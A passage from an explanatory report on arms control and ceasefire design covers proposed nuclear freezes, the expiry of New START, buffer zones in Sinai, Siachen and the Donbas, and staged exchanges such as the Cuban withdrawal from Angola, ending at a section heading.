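### Freezes that nobody concluded

In January 1964, President Johnson had suggested that the two sides explore a broader, verified freeze on the number and characteristics of strategic nuclear missiles and aircraft, and of the systems for defending against them. At the end of that year the United States had roughly 800 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union about 200. The Soviet government refused, and complained that the plan involved inspection without disarmament. Waiting helped it in launcher numbers, because by the time it signed the 1972 agreement it had built more than the United States had. But the 1964 plan would have restricted the United States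 too, and a freeze on characteristics might have stopped multiple warheads before either side deployed them.

In the early 1980s an American protest movement called for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Supporters argued that the arsenals were roughly equal, so neither side would lose by stopping. They also thought a complete halt would be easier to check than a partial one, since any new missile would be a violation. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate rejected one on 31 October that year.

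Equal totals still left the two sides unequal in Europe, where the Soviet Union had deployed SS-20 intermediate-range missiles. NATO had decided in 1979 to deploy American missiles in response, starting in 1983. A freeze before that deployment began would have stopped it and left the SS-20s in place. Spring considers this the proposal's most serious fault, because it would have undermined an American commitment to allies.

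Four years after the Senate vote, the INF treaty eliminated the missiles on both sides. By then the United States had missiles in Europe to trade away, which seems to support those who rejected the freeze. But the same policy might have left both sides with more missiles if the Soviet Union had not changed leaders. Perkovich writes that the United States made its 1981 offer to reduce such missiles to zero partly to win support in Congress for new weapons, and that Mikhail Gorbachev's acceptance came as a surprise.

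Another attempt nearly succeeded in October 2020. New START, the main remaining treaty on American and Russian nuclear forces, was due to expire the following February. The Trump administration offered to extend it for a year if both sides also froze their total numbers of nuclear warheads. Russia at first wanted only the extension, but on 20 October it said it would accept a one-year political commitment to the freeze if the United States added no further conditions.

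The American negotiators then asked the two sides to define a warhead and agree on how to verify the freeze. Russia regarded these requests as further conditions, but they addressed a real problem. New START counted only deployed long-range weapons, while the proposed freeze would also have covered short-range warheads and those in storage. No treaty had set up inspections to count such warheads. Freezing an uncounted stockpile would have had the same weakness as the freeze the Warsaw Pact proposed in Vienna. The talks stalled, and in February 2021 the Biden administration extended New START for five years without the freeze, according to Defense Daily's *Russia Added 100-Plus Warheads Under New START in Last Year*.

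### New START runs out

New START set equal ceilings of 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. A side below the ceilings could still add weapons, and Defense Daily reported that Russia had added more than 100 deployed warheads in a year. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, including inspections, but said it would respect the ceilings.

On 22 September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to New START's ceilings for one year after the treaty expired if the United States acted "in a similar spirit", according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that the offer did not include verification. President Donald Trump said in October that it sounded like a good idea. By January he was saying that if the treaty expired, it expired, and that he would make a better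 agreement, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a research organisation in Washington.

Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, argued for the extra year before a Senate committee in the week the treaty ended. According to the military news site TWZ, she said a year would not delay American preparations for China's build-up, and that without limits Russia could begin adding warheads to its missiles rapidly. In other words, she thought Russia might pull ahead first if both sides were free to build.

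New START expired on 5 February 2026. On the treaty's final day, a news report said Washington and Moscow had agreed to act in good faith and begin discussing an update over the next six months. Hours later, Trump announced that he would seek a new treaty instead (Albertson 2026, *Taking a Deep Breath after the New START Treaty Expires*).

Trump called New START a bad deal that Russia was grossly violating. His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, pointed out that Russia had stopped implementing it in 2023, according to NIPP (2026), an American think tank critical of the treaty. The American government had concluded that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead ceiling during part of 2024, but had not exceeded the treaty's limits on a large scale. The lack of inspections therefore supports the charge of gross violation better than the size of the Russian force does.

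The American refusal also had to do with China, which the treaty did not cover. The Russian newspaper Kommersant explained that Washington did not want to limit its own arsenal while China expanded. A ceiling that is fair between two equals can look unfair to one that also worries about a third state. Perkovich describes the American position as a need to deter Russia and China at the same time. He adds that those who want a larger American force have no plausible way to stop the other two from responding.

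Since February each side has been free to exceed the old ceilings. Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, told parliament on 11 February that Russia would keep to them as long as the United States did, PBS reported. The US Air Force said it could put several warheads on each Minuteman III, which now carries one, and equip all its B-52 bombers to carry nuclear weapons. It would not say what it was doing, according to TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*. Both forces may still be under the ceilings, but neither government has promised the other to stay there, and no inspector can check.

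Trump, Putin and Chinese president Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They announced a dialogue on nuclear risks but no steps toward limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts before it negotiates. But the next day Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said there were no grounds to expect formal talks, either with the United States alone or among all three countries, according to Kommersant (2026).

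By December there were still no negotiations. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, proposed in its *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the three states, along with Britain and France, freeze the size of their nuclear forces as a step toward negotiating cuts. They would also promise not to add warheads to the missiles and bombers they already have.

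### Whether a freeze rewards the leader

Kimball's proposal would leave China far behind. The Polish defence site Portal Obronny gives China about 600 warheads, the United States 3,700 and Russia 4,400, and notes that a freeze would preserve those proportions. Critics are right that a freeze rewards whoever is ahead when it starts, but the state that is behind also has to consider where it would stand later without one.

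In the example of 150 and 100 units, suppose A would otherwise add *a* units a year and B would add *b*. After *t* years the ratio would be (150 + *at*) to (100 + *bt*). The ratio rises above 1.5 only if *a* is more than 1.5 times *b*, but the gap in units grows whenever *a* is larger than *b*.

| Added each year by A and B | Holdings after five years | Ratio of A to B | Effect of a freeze on B |
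|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 10 | 300 and 150 | 2 to 1 | Better on both measures |
| 12 and 10 | 210 and 150 | 1.4 to 1 | Worse ratio, smaller gap |
| 5 and 20 | 175 and 200 | 0.9 to 1 | Stops B from overtaking A |

Japan in 1922 was close to the first row, since the United States could afford to build faster. Measured by launchers, the United States was also close to that row in 1972, because it was behind and the Soviet Union was still building. The Soviet Union in 1964 turned out to be in the third row, although its leaders could not have been certain of that when they refused.

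China is gaining on the United States and Russia. NTI cites American government estimates that China's stockpile has nearly tripled since 2020 and will reach 1,000 warheads by 2030, which means adding about 100 a year. The United States now has roughly six times as many warheads as China, so a freeze would improve China's relative position only if the United States would otherwise add more than 600 a year.

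China would gain more from a freeze on deployed warheads than from a freeze on total stockpiles. The United States keeps many warheads in storage and could load some of them onto missiles without making new ones, which a freeze on deployed warheads would prevent.

China might refuse either version for other reasons. An article in the Hindustan Times says China will not negotiate until it has matched the roughly 1,780 warheads that the United States and Russia each keep ready for use, which it may do around 2035. The article suggests that China wants the power to coerce others as well as protection. Portal Obronny puts more weight on secrecy, since a small force is safer if an enemy does not know where it is. If secrecy is the main concern, a generous level would not by itself persuade China to accept inspections.

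No government knows exactly how fast its rival will build, and the side that is ahead has reason to exaggerate its plans to get a freeze. It can announce a large programme and offer to cancel it. Perkovich warns that if the talks fail, the programme may go ahead and leave a larger arsenal than anyone needed. A one-year freeze limits the harm from misjudging a rival's pace. China would forgo about 100 warheads at its expected pace, and could resume building afterwards if the leading side offered nothing more.

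The side that is ahead can offer to cut its own forces in exchange for a longer freeze. Trump said before the Shenzhen meeting that China had offered to stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons. By Portal Obronny's figures, this would leave the United States with 1,700 weapons and China with 600, still almost three times as many. Trump said such a cut would be hard for him to make.

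## Drawing lines and zones on disputed territory

Unlike a ceiling on warheads, which applies wherever a state keeps them, a withdrawal needs a line on a map, often across land that both sides claim. Soldiers have to know where to stop, but a government that stops its army at a line may worry that its rival will later treat the line as the border.

### The drafting tools

Negotiators usually address this worry by writing that the line is purely military and "without prejudice" to either side's claims. Egypt and Israel agreed in their 1949 armistice that the line between their armies was "not to be construed in any sense as a political or territorial boundary". India and Pakistan used similar wording for the line of control in Kashmir in 1972. Such a clause protects a legal claim, but the side that holds the land can still build roads and move people in. The states that signed the Antarctic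 Treaty in 1959 tried to deal with this by agreeing that nothing a government did in Antarctica while the treaty was in force could support a claim.

The parties also need a map that shows the line and, ideally, where each army stands on the day they sign. The *Israel-Syria Disengagement Agreement, 30 May 1974* required officers from both armies to sign the map as well as the text. For a 1975 agreement, Egypt and Israel used an American map at a scale of 1:100,000, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General*. At that scale, a pen line half a millimetre wide covers a strip 50 metres wide, so surveyors still have to mark the line on the ground.

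A buffer is a strip between the armies that neither may enter. It keeps nervous soldiers apart and makes violations easy to recognise, because the presence of any soldier from either army is a violation. Behind the buffer, each side may keep only a small force. Israel and Syria could each have 6,000 men, 75 tanks and 36 short-range artillery pieces in the ten kilometres on their side of the buffer, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's report *Limited Forces Accord Signed UN Observer Unit Approved*. These limits lengthen breakout time, because an army planning an attack would first have to bring more tanks forward, and the other side could see them coming.

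Somebody also has to govern the land the soldiers leave. Peacekeepers can guard an empty buffer, but people living in one need police and courts, and the state that provides them will appear to own the land. Israel and Syria settled this by leaving the buffer under Syrian civil administration. The parties to the Hodeidah agreement left governing to undefined "local" forces, with the results described earlier.

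### Sinai: separating the armies

Egypt and Israel used all of these tools between 1974 and 1982. Israel had occupied the Sinai peninsula in 1967. In October 1973 Egyptian troops crossed the Suez Canal into Sinai, and Israeli forces then crossed the other way and surrounded part of the Egyptian army. When the fighting stopped, each country had troops on the other's side of the canal.

Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, mediated the disengagement agreement that Egypt and Israel signed on 18 January 1974. The United Nations' *Letter dated 18 January 1974 from the Secretary-General* (1974) gives its terms. Egypt could keep troops on the east bank, up to a line marked A on the map. Israel would withdraw all its forces behind a second line, B, farther east. The United Nations Emergency Force, UNEF, would hold the land between the lines, with no soldiers from permanent members of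 the Security Council, which kept American and Soviet troops out of the buffer.

Egypt and Israel left the troop limits out of the published text and put them in a separate, secret document, as JTA's *Demobilization Follows Disengagement Accord* reported at the time. The document was written as an American proposal that each government accepted, so President Anwar Sadat did not have to promise Israel publicly that he would limit Egyptian troops on Egyptian soil. Each side could have 7,000 men and 30 tanks in its limited zone. The secrecy made it harder for outsiders to judge compliance. An unconfirmed report in JTA's *Israel Egypt Agree on Disengagement* gave the correct number of tanks but put the Egyptian force at about 3,000 men.

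In September 1975 Israel agreed to withdraw farther, giving up the Gidi and Mitla passes, the main routes through the hills of western Sinai, and the oil fields at Abu Rudeis. The two sides had begun far apart on force limits. An American briefing paper in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library gives their positions:

| Limited zone | Israel's proposal | Egypt's proposal | Agreed in 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
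| Soldiers | 7,000 | 21,000 | 8,000 |
| Tanks | 75 | 150 | 75 |
| Artillery pieces | 36 | 120 | 72 |
| Anti-aircraft missiles | None | 15 battalions | None |

The Americans had drafted limits of their own but didn't show them to either side because they thought the gap between the two was too wide. The final figures were much closer to Israel's than to Egypt's. Egypt probably accepted them because it was getting back the passes and the oil, which mattered more to it than having another 13,000 soldiers near the buffer.

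Israel was reluctant to leave the passes partly because its surveillance station there could detect Egyptian preparations for an attack. Under the agreement, Israel kept the station even though it would now be inside the buffer, and Egypt could build one too. Up to 200 American civilians ran watch stations and electronic sensors at the passes and reported any troop movement to both governments and to UNEF. Each side could also fly reconnaissance aircraft as far as the middle of the buffer on an agreed schedule.

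The United States also made promises outside the agreement. It signed three other documents with Israel on the same day, covering matters such as aid and arms, and gave assurances to Egypt, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel-United States Memorandum of Understanding* (1975). The American government did not publish the documents, but newspapers soon did. The main text, in the U.S. State Department's *Egyptian-Israeli Disengagement Agreement*, was "not a final peace agreement". It would stay in force until the parties replaced it, so neither army could count on its obligations lapsing on a set date.

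### Sinai: the treaty and its four zones

Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty on 26 March 1979 under which Israel would leave Sinai in two stages. In the first nine months it would withdraw to a line from near El Arish, on the Mediterranean, to Ras Muhammad, at the southern tip. It would leave the rest by April 1982. The two countries would exchange ambassadors after the first stage, according to an annex printed by JTA.

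The treaty divided the border region into four zones, each with its own limits:

| Zone | Where | Soldiers | Tanks | Artillery pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Western Sinai | 22,000 Egyptian | 230 | 126 |
| B | Central Sinai | 4,000 Egyptian border troops | 0 | 0 |
| C | Eastern Sinai | No Egyptian soldiers, only civil police and peacekeepers | 0 | 0 |
| D | A narrow strip inside Israel | 4,000 Israeli | 0 | 0 |

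Egypt accepted limits across all of Sinai, while Israel accepted them only in Zone D, a strip on its side of the border. But Zone D mattered politically, because the earlier limited zones had all been on Egyptian land. Zones B and C gave Israel warning time, because Egyptian tanks would have to cross more than 100 kilometres of desert where they were not allowed.

The negotiators expected the United Nations to supply the peacekeepers. The Soviet Union opposed this, and UNEF's mandate lapsed in July 1979. In 1981, Egypt, Israel and the United States created a separate body, the Multinational Force and Observers. It took up positions in April 1982 as the last Israeli troops left. Because it is not part of the UN, no member of the Security Council can veto its mandate.

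Sinai's geography made this easier. Most of the peninsula is open desert, so tanks are hard to hide and peacekeepers had few towns to police. It is also wide enough that, after the withdrawals of 1974 and 1975, most of it still lay between Israel's border and the Egyptian army. Israel had built settlements in Sinai, but the settlers numbered only in the thousands. Even so, Israeli soldiers had to drag some of them out in 1982.

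The parties could also use an existing border. The treaty adopted the boundary between Egypt and the former British mandate of Palestine, "without prejudice to the issue of the status of the Gaza Strip". They still disagreed about some of the boundary markers, including those at Taba, a resort area on the Red Sea. Arbitrators awarded Taba to Egypt in 1988, and Israel handed it over the next year. The disengagements of 1974 and 1975 came before the treaty, so the agreed border cannot explain their success. But Israel had never annexed Sinai, so withdrawing from part of it did not weaken a claim to sovereignty.

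Israel and Syria used the same tools and American mediator on the Golan Heights. They never agreed on a border, and Israel in effect annexed its part of the Golan in 1981. But the buffer kept their armies apart for fifty years, until Israeli troops entered it in December 2024 after the Syrian government fell. Buffers and force limits can therefore preserve a truce without a territorial settlement, although Israel would not leave Sinai completely without one.

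### Siachen: a record that one side will not sign

The Siachen Glacier, in the mountains north of Kashmir, is about 75 kilometres long and has no permanent inhabitants. When Indian and Pakistani officers described their ceasefire line in 1949, they specified it only to a point short of the glacier and wrote that it continued "thence north to the glaciers". India reads this as a line along the Saltoro Ridge, west of Siachen, which leaves the glacier on India's side. Pakistan draws the line northeast to the Karakoram Pass, which puts the glacier on Pakistan's side.

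In April 1984 Indian troops occupied the main passes on the ridge. Pakistani troops have held lower ground to the west since then. The two armies have observed a ceasefire there since 2003. Avalanches, altitude and cold have killed more soldiers than the fighting. An avalanche in April 2012 killed 140 people at a Pakistani base.

Both governments have said since 1989 that they want to redeploy their forces. India wants both sides to record present positions on a signed map before anyone leaves. If Pakistani soldiers climbed the ridge afterwards, the map would prove that they had broken the withdrawal agreement. Pakistan considers the Indian occupation a breach of the 1972 agreement on Kashmir. It fears that signing a map showing Indian troops along the ridge would help India argue that the border belongs there.

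A without-prejudice clause is meant for this situation, and in November 1992 one nearly led to an agreement. A draft from those talks would have had the two sides list the positions they were leaving in an annex, without giving either side a legal basis for a claim. N. N. Vohra, who led the Indian delegation, later recalled that the text was ready to sign the next morning, but that his government told him overnight to wait. The two sides have not come as close to an agreement since.

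Specialists have suggested several ways around the dispute. In 2007 two retired brigadiers, Asad Hakeem of Pakistan and Gurmeet Kanwal of India, worked out a monitoring plan with Sandia National Laboratories in the United States that combined satellite images, aircraft, ground sensors and joint inspections. Others have proposed a scientific station or a peace park, which would give both countries a civilian presence and a reason to keep soldiers away. In 2012 a group of retired officers from both countries proposed that the two sides jointly record their positions and exchange the records before withdrawing, without either side accepting the other's claims.

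Satellite images can show where every post was, so the parties do not strictly need a signed map to establish the facts. But India wants Pakistan to acknowledge the positions by signing one, and Pakistan objects to doing so, which better imagery would not resolve.

Early detection does not remove India's risk either, because it meets Nitze's standard only if India could then respond effectively. Sensors might reveal a Pakistani patrol on the ridge within hours, but Indian troops would then have to attack uphill against soldiers already dug in. In 1999 Pakistani soldiers occupied heights near Kargil, farther west, which Indian troops had left for the winter, and India fought for weeks to drive them out. Many Indian officers concluded that they could not safely leave the ridge, whatever Pakistan signed. The government may agree, in which case its demand for a map is partly a way to avoid withdrawing.

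Siachen has some of the advantages of Sinai, including having almost no civilians. But India rejects outside mediation, so there is no guarantor, and the parties have no accepted border to return to. India also has no good defensive position behind the Saltoro Ridge, whereas Israel could give up the Sinai passes in 1975 and set up a defence farther east. The thirteenth round of talks, in June 2012, ended without agreement.

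### Donbas: who leaves, and who comes in

The Donbas consists of two regions in eastern Ukraine, Donetsk and Luhansk. By December 2025 Russia had captured most of Luhansk and about 70% of Donetsk. It demanded the rest, while Ukraine wanted to stop the fighting where the armies stood. American mediators have tried to resolve this disagreement with a demilitarized zone.

American negotiators first proposed a demilitarized zone in Donetsk in a 28-point plan, drafted with Russian involvement, that leaked in November 2025. Ukraine would withdraw from the part of Donetsk it still held, about 2,500 square miles. Russian forces would stay out of that land, and Russia would give back about 700 square miles elsewhere. Both area estimates come from *The Unfinished Plan for Peace in Ukraine*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

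The plan did not leave the two sides' legal claims open. One sentence would recognise Donetsk as "de facto" Russian, which would preserve Ukraine's legal claim, but another would make the zone internationally recognised Russian territory. CSIS also found no mechanism for keeping the zone demilitarized. Both armies would have to withdraw before the ceasefire began, so soldiers would leave their trenches under fire. CSIS suggested stopping the fighting first, then allowing perhaps 30 days for the withdrawals.

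Britain, France and Germany answered with a draft without such a zone. Ukraine would promise not to retake occupied land by force, and talks about territory would start from the front line. The draft was closer to the Sinai method because it separated where the armies stopped from who owned the land.

Ukraine then demanded that, if a zone required its troops to pull back, Russian troops pull back an equal distance and third countries supervise the area, according to *Dispute over peace* (Konończuk, Nieczypor and Rodkiewicz, 2025), published by a Polish research institute. The American draft at that point did not ask Russia to leave the zone's eastern edge, European Pravda (2025) reported, citing the Financial Times. Just before Christmas, President Volodymyr Zelensky confirmed he would accept a mutual withdrawal under international monitoring if Ukrainians approved it in a referendum, according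 to Arab News' *Zelensky says he's open to creating demilitarized zone in Ukraine's industrial heartland* (2025). He wanted a real ceasefire of at least 60 days before the vote, according to Soha (2026), a Vietnamese news site.

Ukraine had a military reason to insist on this. The land it would vacate contains its last major line of defence in the Donbas. If Ukraine alone withdrew, the Russian army could cross the undefended zone before Ukraine had built new defences on the far side. Israel's withdrawal from Sinai was also largely one-sided, but Egypt accepted tight limits on its forces there. The 28-point plan, by contrast, capped the whole Ukrainian army at 600,000 and placed no limit on the Russian units next to the zone.

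Russia understood "demilitarized" differently. Yuri Ushakov, an aide to President Vladimir Putin, said Moscow could accept a zone if Russian police or the National Guard patrolled it, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian officials reject latest Donbas proposal from US*. The National Guard is an armed force under the president's command that has armoured vehicles and took part in the 2022 invasion. Under this condition, Russia would have governed the zone without formally sending in its army, and Ukraine would have given up its defences for little in return.

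At talks in Geneva in February 2026, the Americans suggested a compromise in which both armies would leave part of the Donbas and a civilian administration, possibly with Russian and Ukrainian members, would run it. Oleksandr Merezhko, who chairs the Ukrainian parliament's foreign affairs committee, objected that Ukraine would still have to abandon its fortified towns. "They are trying to disguise the withdrawal," he told the Kyiv Independent. He also rejected comparisons with the demilitarized zone in Korea, which is far shorter than the Ukrainian front. A joint administration would also have required the two states to agree on whose law applied and who could make arrests, while each regarded the other's officials as occupiers.

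Zelensky did report that all sides in Geneva had agreed on one point, that the United States would be mainly responsible for monitoring a ceasefire. The United States had much the same role at the Sinai passes, although UN troops also controlled access to the buffer there.

| Proposal | Who withdraws | From which line | Who enters or polices the zone | Who monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28-point plan, November 2025 | Ukraine | Front line in Donetsk | No Russian forces; police not specified | A council under President Trump, for the whole agreement |
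| European draft, November 2025 | Neither side in the Donbas | Front line is the starting point for talks | No zone | To be agreed, under American supervision |
| Ukraine's terms, December 2025 | Both, by equal distances | Front line | Neither army | International forces |
| Russia's condition | Ukraine | Front line in Donetsk | Russian police or National Guard | Not specified |
| Joint administration, February 2026 | Both, from part of the Donbas | Not published | Civilian officials, possibly from both sides | United States, for any ceasefire |
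| American plan, October 2026 | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published |

### The autumn 2026 talks

Negotiations then stopped for nine months. In October 2026 The Economist reported a new American plan that included a demilitarized zone in the Donbas. Ukraine would give up its bid to join NATO in return for investment and membership of the European Union, and Russia would get relief from sanctions. Meduza's *The U.S. proposes a demilitarized zone in Donbas* (2026) reports that only this outline became public. When asked about Ukrainian concessions, Putin said the land was "the territory of historical Russia" and that it was inappropriate to speak of Ukraine losing it.

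Five days later Zelensky described an American proposal for a buffer on both sides of the front line (The New Voice of Ukraine, *U.S. proposed demilitarized zones in Donbas and on Kinburn Spit*, 2026). He was listing ideas from almost a year of talks, so this may not have been the October plan. Another idea was to demilitarize part of the Kinburn Spit, a strip of land on the Black Sea coast, and leave it under Ukrainian control. Zelensky said Ukraine had been willing to discuss this. The spit's advantage is that it is small and far from the main Ukrainian defences, but an agreement there would do nothing to resolve the dispute over Donetsk.

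Russian and Ukrainian negotiators met in Abu Dhabi in November, with American mediation, but made no concrete progress on territory, according to Cook's *Zelensky Says He Is Making a ‘Very Big Compromise’ to Putin* (2026). The Americans also raised a new possibility with Kyiv, that Ukraine could either give up the Donbas and become a full member of NATO or stop at the front line with other security guarantees. The Romanian newspaper Adevărul (2026) attributed this account to the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. Zelensky said it was "the first time this had been raised", according to The Irish Times' *Ukraine Donbas ask signals potential shift in Washington’s negotiation tactics* (2026).

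NATO membership would give Ukraine a stronger guarantor than Egypt or Israel had in 1975, which might make up for the lost defences. But Ukraine would have to give up the land without knowing whether the guarantee would follow, because every NATO member has to approve a new member. Russia has also fought partly to keep Ukraine out of the alliance. UNIAN's *Trump's Special Representative Revealed Details of Negotiations to End the War* reports that Washington wants the two sides to settle territory and guarantees together, which suggests it sees the timing problem.

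President Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus claimed in an interview published on 25 November that Russia, Ukraine and the United States had agreed on a demilitarized zone at the end of 2025. He said the deal collapsed after an alleged drone attack on one of Putin's residences that December. His claim is hard to reconcile with the fact that Russia gave no public sign of accepting any withdrawal that month. But Jared Kushner, an American envoy, says leaders on both sides take very different positions in private.

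At the end of November Zelensky repeated that Ukraine would accept a ceasefire on the front line, calling it a "very big compromise", according to Meduza's *Zelensky says Ukraine is ready for a ceasefire along the front line* (2026). Kushner and his fellow envoy, Steve Witkoff, briefed a Senate committee behind closed doors on 1 December. Senator Chris Coons said afterward that he still had no detailed grasp of "exactly what is on the table", according to Meduza's *Witkoff and Kushner brief the Senate on Russia–Ukraine peace talks* (2026). The mediators had not announced a date for the next round, and Moscow still rejected foreign peacekeepers, according to Fakti's Bulgarian report *Witkoff*. Without peacekeepers, American monitors might be able to report who had entered a zone, but they would have no force on the ground to keep anyone out.

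## Deciding who moves first

In most freezes and withdrawals, one side has for a time given more than it has received, as Ukraine would between giving up the Donbas and joining NATO. This happens because an army needs weeks to leave a province and a guarantor may need months to arrive. Negotiators can rarely avoid the imbalance, but they can choose which side it disadvantages and how large it becomes.

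### Ways to order an exchange

In the simplest order, one side finishes before the other begins, as when the Soviet Union removed its bombers from Cuba without a formal American pledge. A state may agree to go first if it wants to leave anyway, or if it is strong enough to survive a broken promise.

Rivals can also act at the same moment, as when two governments exchange prisoners on a bridge. This works if both handovers are quick and both sides can watch. Armies take longer to withdraw, so two that start on the same day may finish on different days.

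A slow exchange can proceed in stages, as Israel's withdrawal from Sinai did. The stages can have fixed dates, which are hard to argue about, but then a party may have to keep conceding after the other has stopped. If each stage instead depends on proof that the other side has met a condition, whoever judges the proof gains power over the whole agreement. The parties can also dispute the order of the steps, as they did under the Minsk II agreement of 2015 on eastern Ukraine.

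A neutral party can hold one side's payment until the other side does what it promised. Before Iran released 52 American hostages in January 1981, the United States moved almost $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank. Algeria released the money once it had certified that the hostages had left Iran. Money suits this arrangement because a bank can hold it safely and divide it exactly, while land is harder because a neutral party needs troops to hold it.

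### Why some concessions are hard to trade

A concession is reversible if the side that made it can undo it quickly and easily. A government can reimpose suspended sanctions within days, but it cannot recover money it has paid out. A state that has melted down its tanks needs years to replace them.

Suppose A destroys 100 missiles and B suspends sanctions in return. Once the missiles are gone, B can restore the sanctions and A has no comparable response. A will therefore want something as permanent as what it gives, or it will offer to put the missiles in storage instead. But if both sides make only reversible concessions, each has to prepare for the other to reverse its own. Each keeps crews trained and factories open, which the other may take as evidence of bad faith.

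Negotiators can overlook some permanent concessions. Inspectors who have seen the layout of a base cannot forget it. A side also cannot recover a year spent under a freeze if its rival used that year to improve a weapon the freeze did not cover.

Sometimes both sides want an arrangement to be permanent. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the American economist Thomas Schelling suggests that two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to destroy whatever makes it useful. Neither would then have to trust the other's promise, but both would have to give up the island as a base.

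### Small steps, and the trouble with the last one

Schelling's 1956 essay also contains the classic argument for instalments. He imagines two parties who each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays second is tempted to keep the money, so neither wants to pay first. If they divide the sum into small consecutive payments, each can test the other without risking more than one payment, and stop as soon as the other stops.

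Schelling thought that small bargains also build trust, because each party can show that it values future dealings more than a quick gain. He applied the same reasoning to threats. A donor's threat to end all aid over a minor misuse of funds may not be believable, but a threat to make a small cut for each misuse probably is. If an agreement is carried out in steps, the parties can therefore answer a missed step with a small penalty instead of ending the whole agreement.

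Suppose two sides exchange concessions in ten steps and value later gains as much as immediate ones. At each step, each side gives up something worth 10 to itself and 12 to the other, so if both comply, each gains 2. A side that cheats receives the 12 without giving up the 10, which leaves it 10 better off at that step than if it had complied. The other side notices at once and ends the exchange, so the cheater loses the 2 it would have gained at every later step.

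A side that cheats at step *k* gains 10 and forfeits 2 × (10 − *k*).

| Step | Gain from cheating | Later gains forfeited | Forfeited if compliance also earns a lasting benefit of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 18 | 28 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| 9 | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Early in the exchange, a side that cheats loses more than it gains. From step 6 on, it gains more than it loses, because too little of the exchange is left to lose. The problem is worse than the table suggests. Both sides can see that cheating is worthwhile at step 10, so each expects the other to cheat then. Neither then has anything to lose by cheating at step 9, so both will cheat there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier step, back to step 1, so two sides who know when the exchange ends, and who both reason this way, never start it.

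A lasting benefit can prevent this. Suppose each side will receive something worth at least 10, such as trade or a quiet border, after the last step, but only if both have complied throughout. A side that cheats at step 10 then loses at least as much as it gains, and the earlier steps hold as well.

Small steps still help, because they reduce how large the lasting benefit has to be. If each side gave up something it valued at 100 in a single exchange, the benefit would have to be worth 100. With ten equal steps it has to be worth 10, and with twenty, only 5. Slow detection removes some of this advantage. If each side learned of cheating one step late in a ten-step exchange, a side could cheat at both steps 9 and 10 before the other responded. It would gain 20, so the lasting benefit would have to be worth 20, as if the exchange had only five steps.

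People do not usually reason all the way back from the last round to the first. In 1986 Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker reported an experiment in which students played a similar ten-round game 25 times with changing partners. Experienced players typically cooperated until near the end and then cheated, but with more practice they began to cheat earlier. Governments may also be more patient than the theory predicts, although unlike the students they do not get to play the whole game 25 times.

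The example also assumes that every step is equally important. If a state has sent home nine of its ten divisions and relies on the tenth to deter an attack, it risks much more by sending home the last division than it did by sending home the first.

### Angola and Namibia: 50,000 soldiers in 27 months

Cuban troops went to Angola in 1975 to support its Marxist government against rivals that included UNITA, a rebel movement backed by South Africa and the United States. South Africa governed neighbouring Namibia and was fighting the Namibian independence movement, SWAPO. The Security Council approved a plan for Namibian independence in 1978, but by the early 1980s a new condition was blocking it. Cuban troops would also have to leave Angola, a requirement diplomats called "linkage". The United Nations objected that this had nothing to do with the plan, but the condition remained until the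 parties negotiated the South African and Cuban withdrawals together in 1988.

Fidel Castro at first wanted four years to withdraw Cuban troops from Angola, but South Africa wanted them out within one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Cuban Catch in Angola Peace Terms*. The positions later narrowed to 30 and 24 months, and the two sides settled on 27, according to the Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa Joins in Angola Pact; Talks on Cuban Pullout Continue*.

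They also tried smaller steps before signing a final agreement. In the summer of 1988, Angola and Cuba agreed to press SWAPO to move its forces north of the 16th parallel, inside Angola, once South African troops had left the country (Wilson Center, 1988).

Angola, Cuba and South Africa signed the main accord on 22 December 1988. In the United Nations' *Agreement among the People's Republic of Angola, the Republic of Cuba* (1988), South Africa promised to leave Namibia, and the other two promised to carry out a separate agreement on the Cuban troops. That second agreement, the United Nations' *Acuerdo entre el Gobierno de la República de Cuba y el Gobierno* (1988), contains the Cuban timetable. Combined with the UN plan for Namibia, it produced this sequence:

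| Deadline | Cuba in Angola | South Africa in Namibia |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1 April 1989 | 3,000 soldiers gone | |
| 1 April 1989 | | Ceasefire; troops confined to base |
| Mid-May 1989 | | No more than 12,000 soldiers left |
| Late June 1989 | | No more than 1,500 left, at two bases |
| 1 August 1989 | All troops north of the 15th parallel | |
| 31 October 1989 | All troops north of the 13th parallel | |
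| 1 November 1989 | 25,000 gone | |
| A week after the UN certifies Namibia's election | | Last soldiers leave |
| 1 April 1990 | 33,000 gone | |
| 1 October 1990 | 38,000 gone | |
| 1 July 1991 | All 50,000 gone | |

Cuba made a small first withdrawal before South Africa had to do anything. By the Namibian election in November 1989, half the Cuban troops were to be gone and the rest about 300 miles from the border, while South Africa was to be down to 1,500 men. Neither side had to make its largest concession while the other was still at full strength.

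The end of the timetable was less balanced. The Press noted in *Cubans to leave Angola* (1988), before the parties signed, that South Africa would lose Namibia for good while thousands of Cubans were still in Angola. The last group to leave, 12,000 soldiers, was the second largest, and it was due to go when South Africa had nothing left to withhold. In the United States, the Heritage Foundation also distrusted the terms. Its *Angola at the Crossroads* called for guarantees that the settlement would not endanger UNITA and that Cuban forces would not intimidate Namibian voters.

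### How the sequence survived two crises

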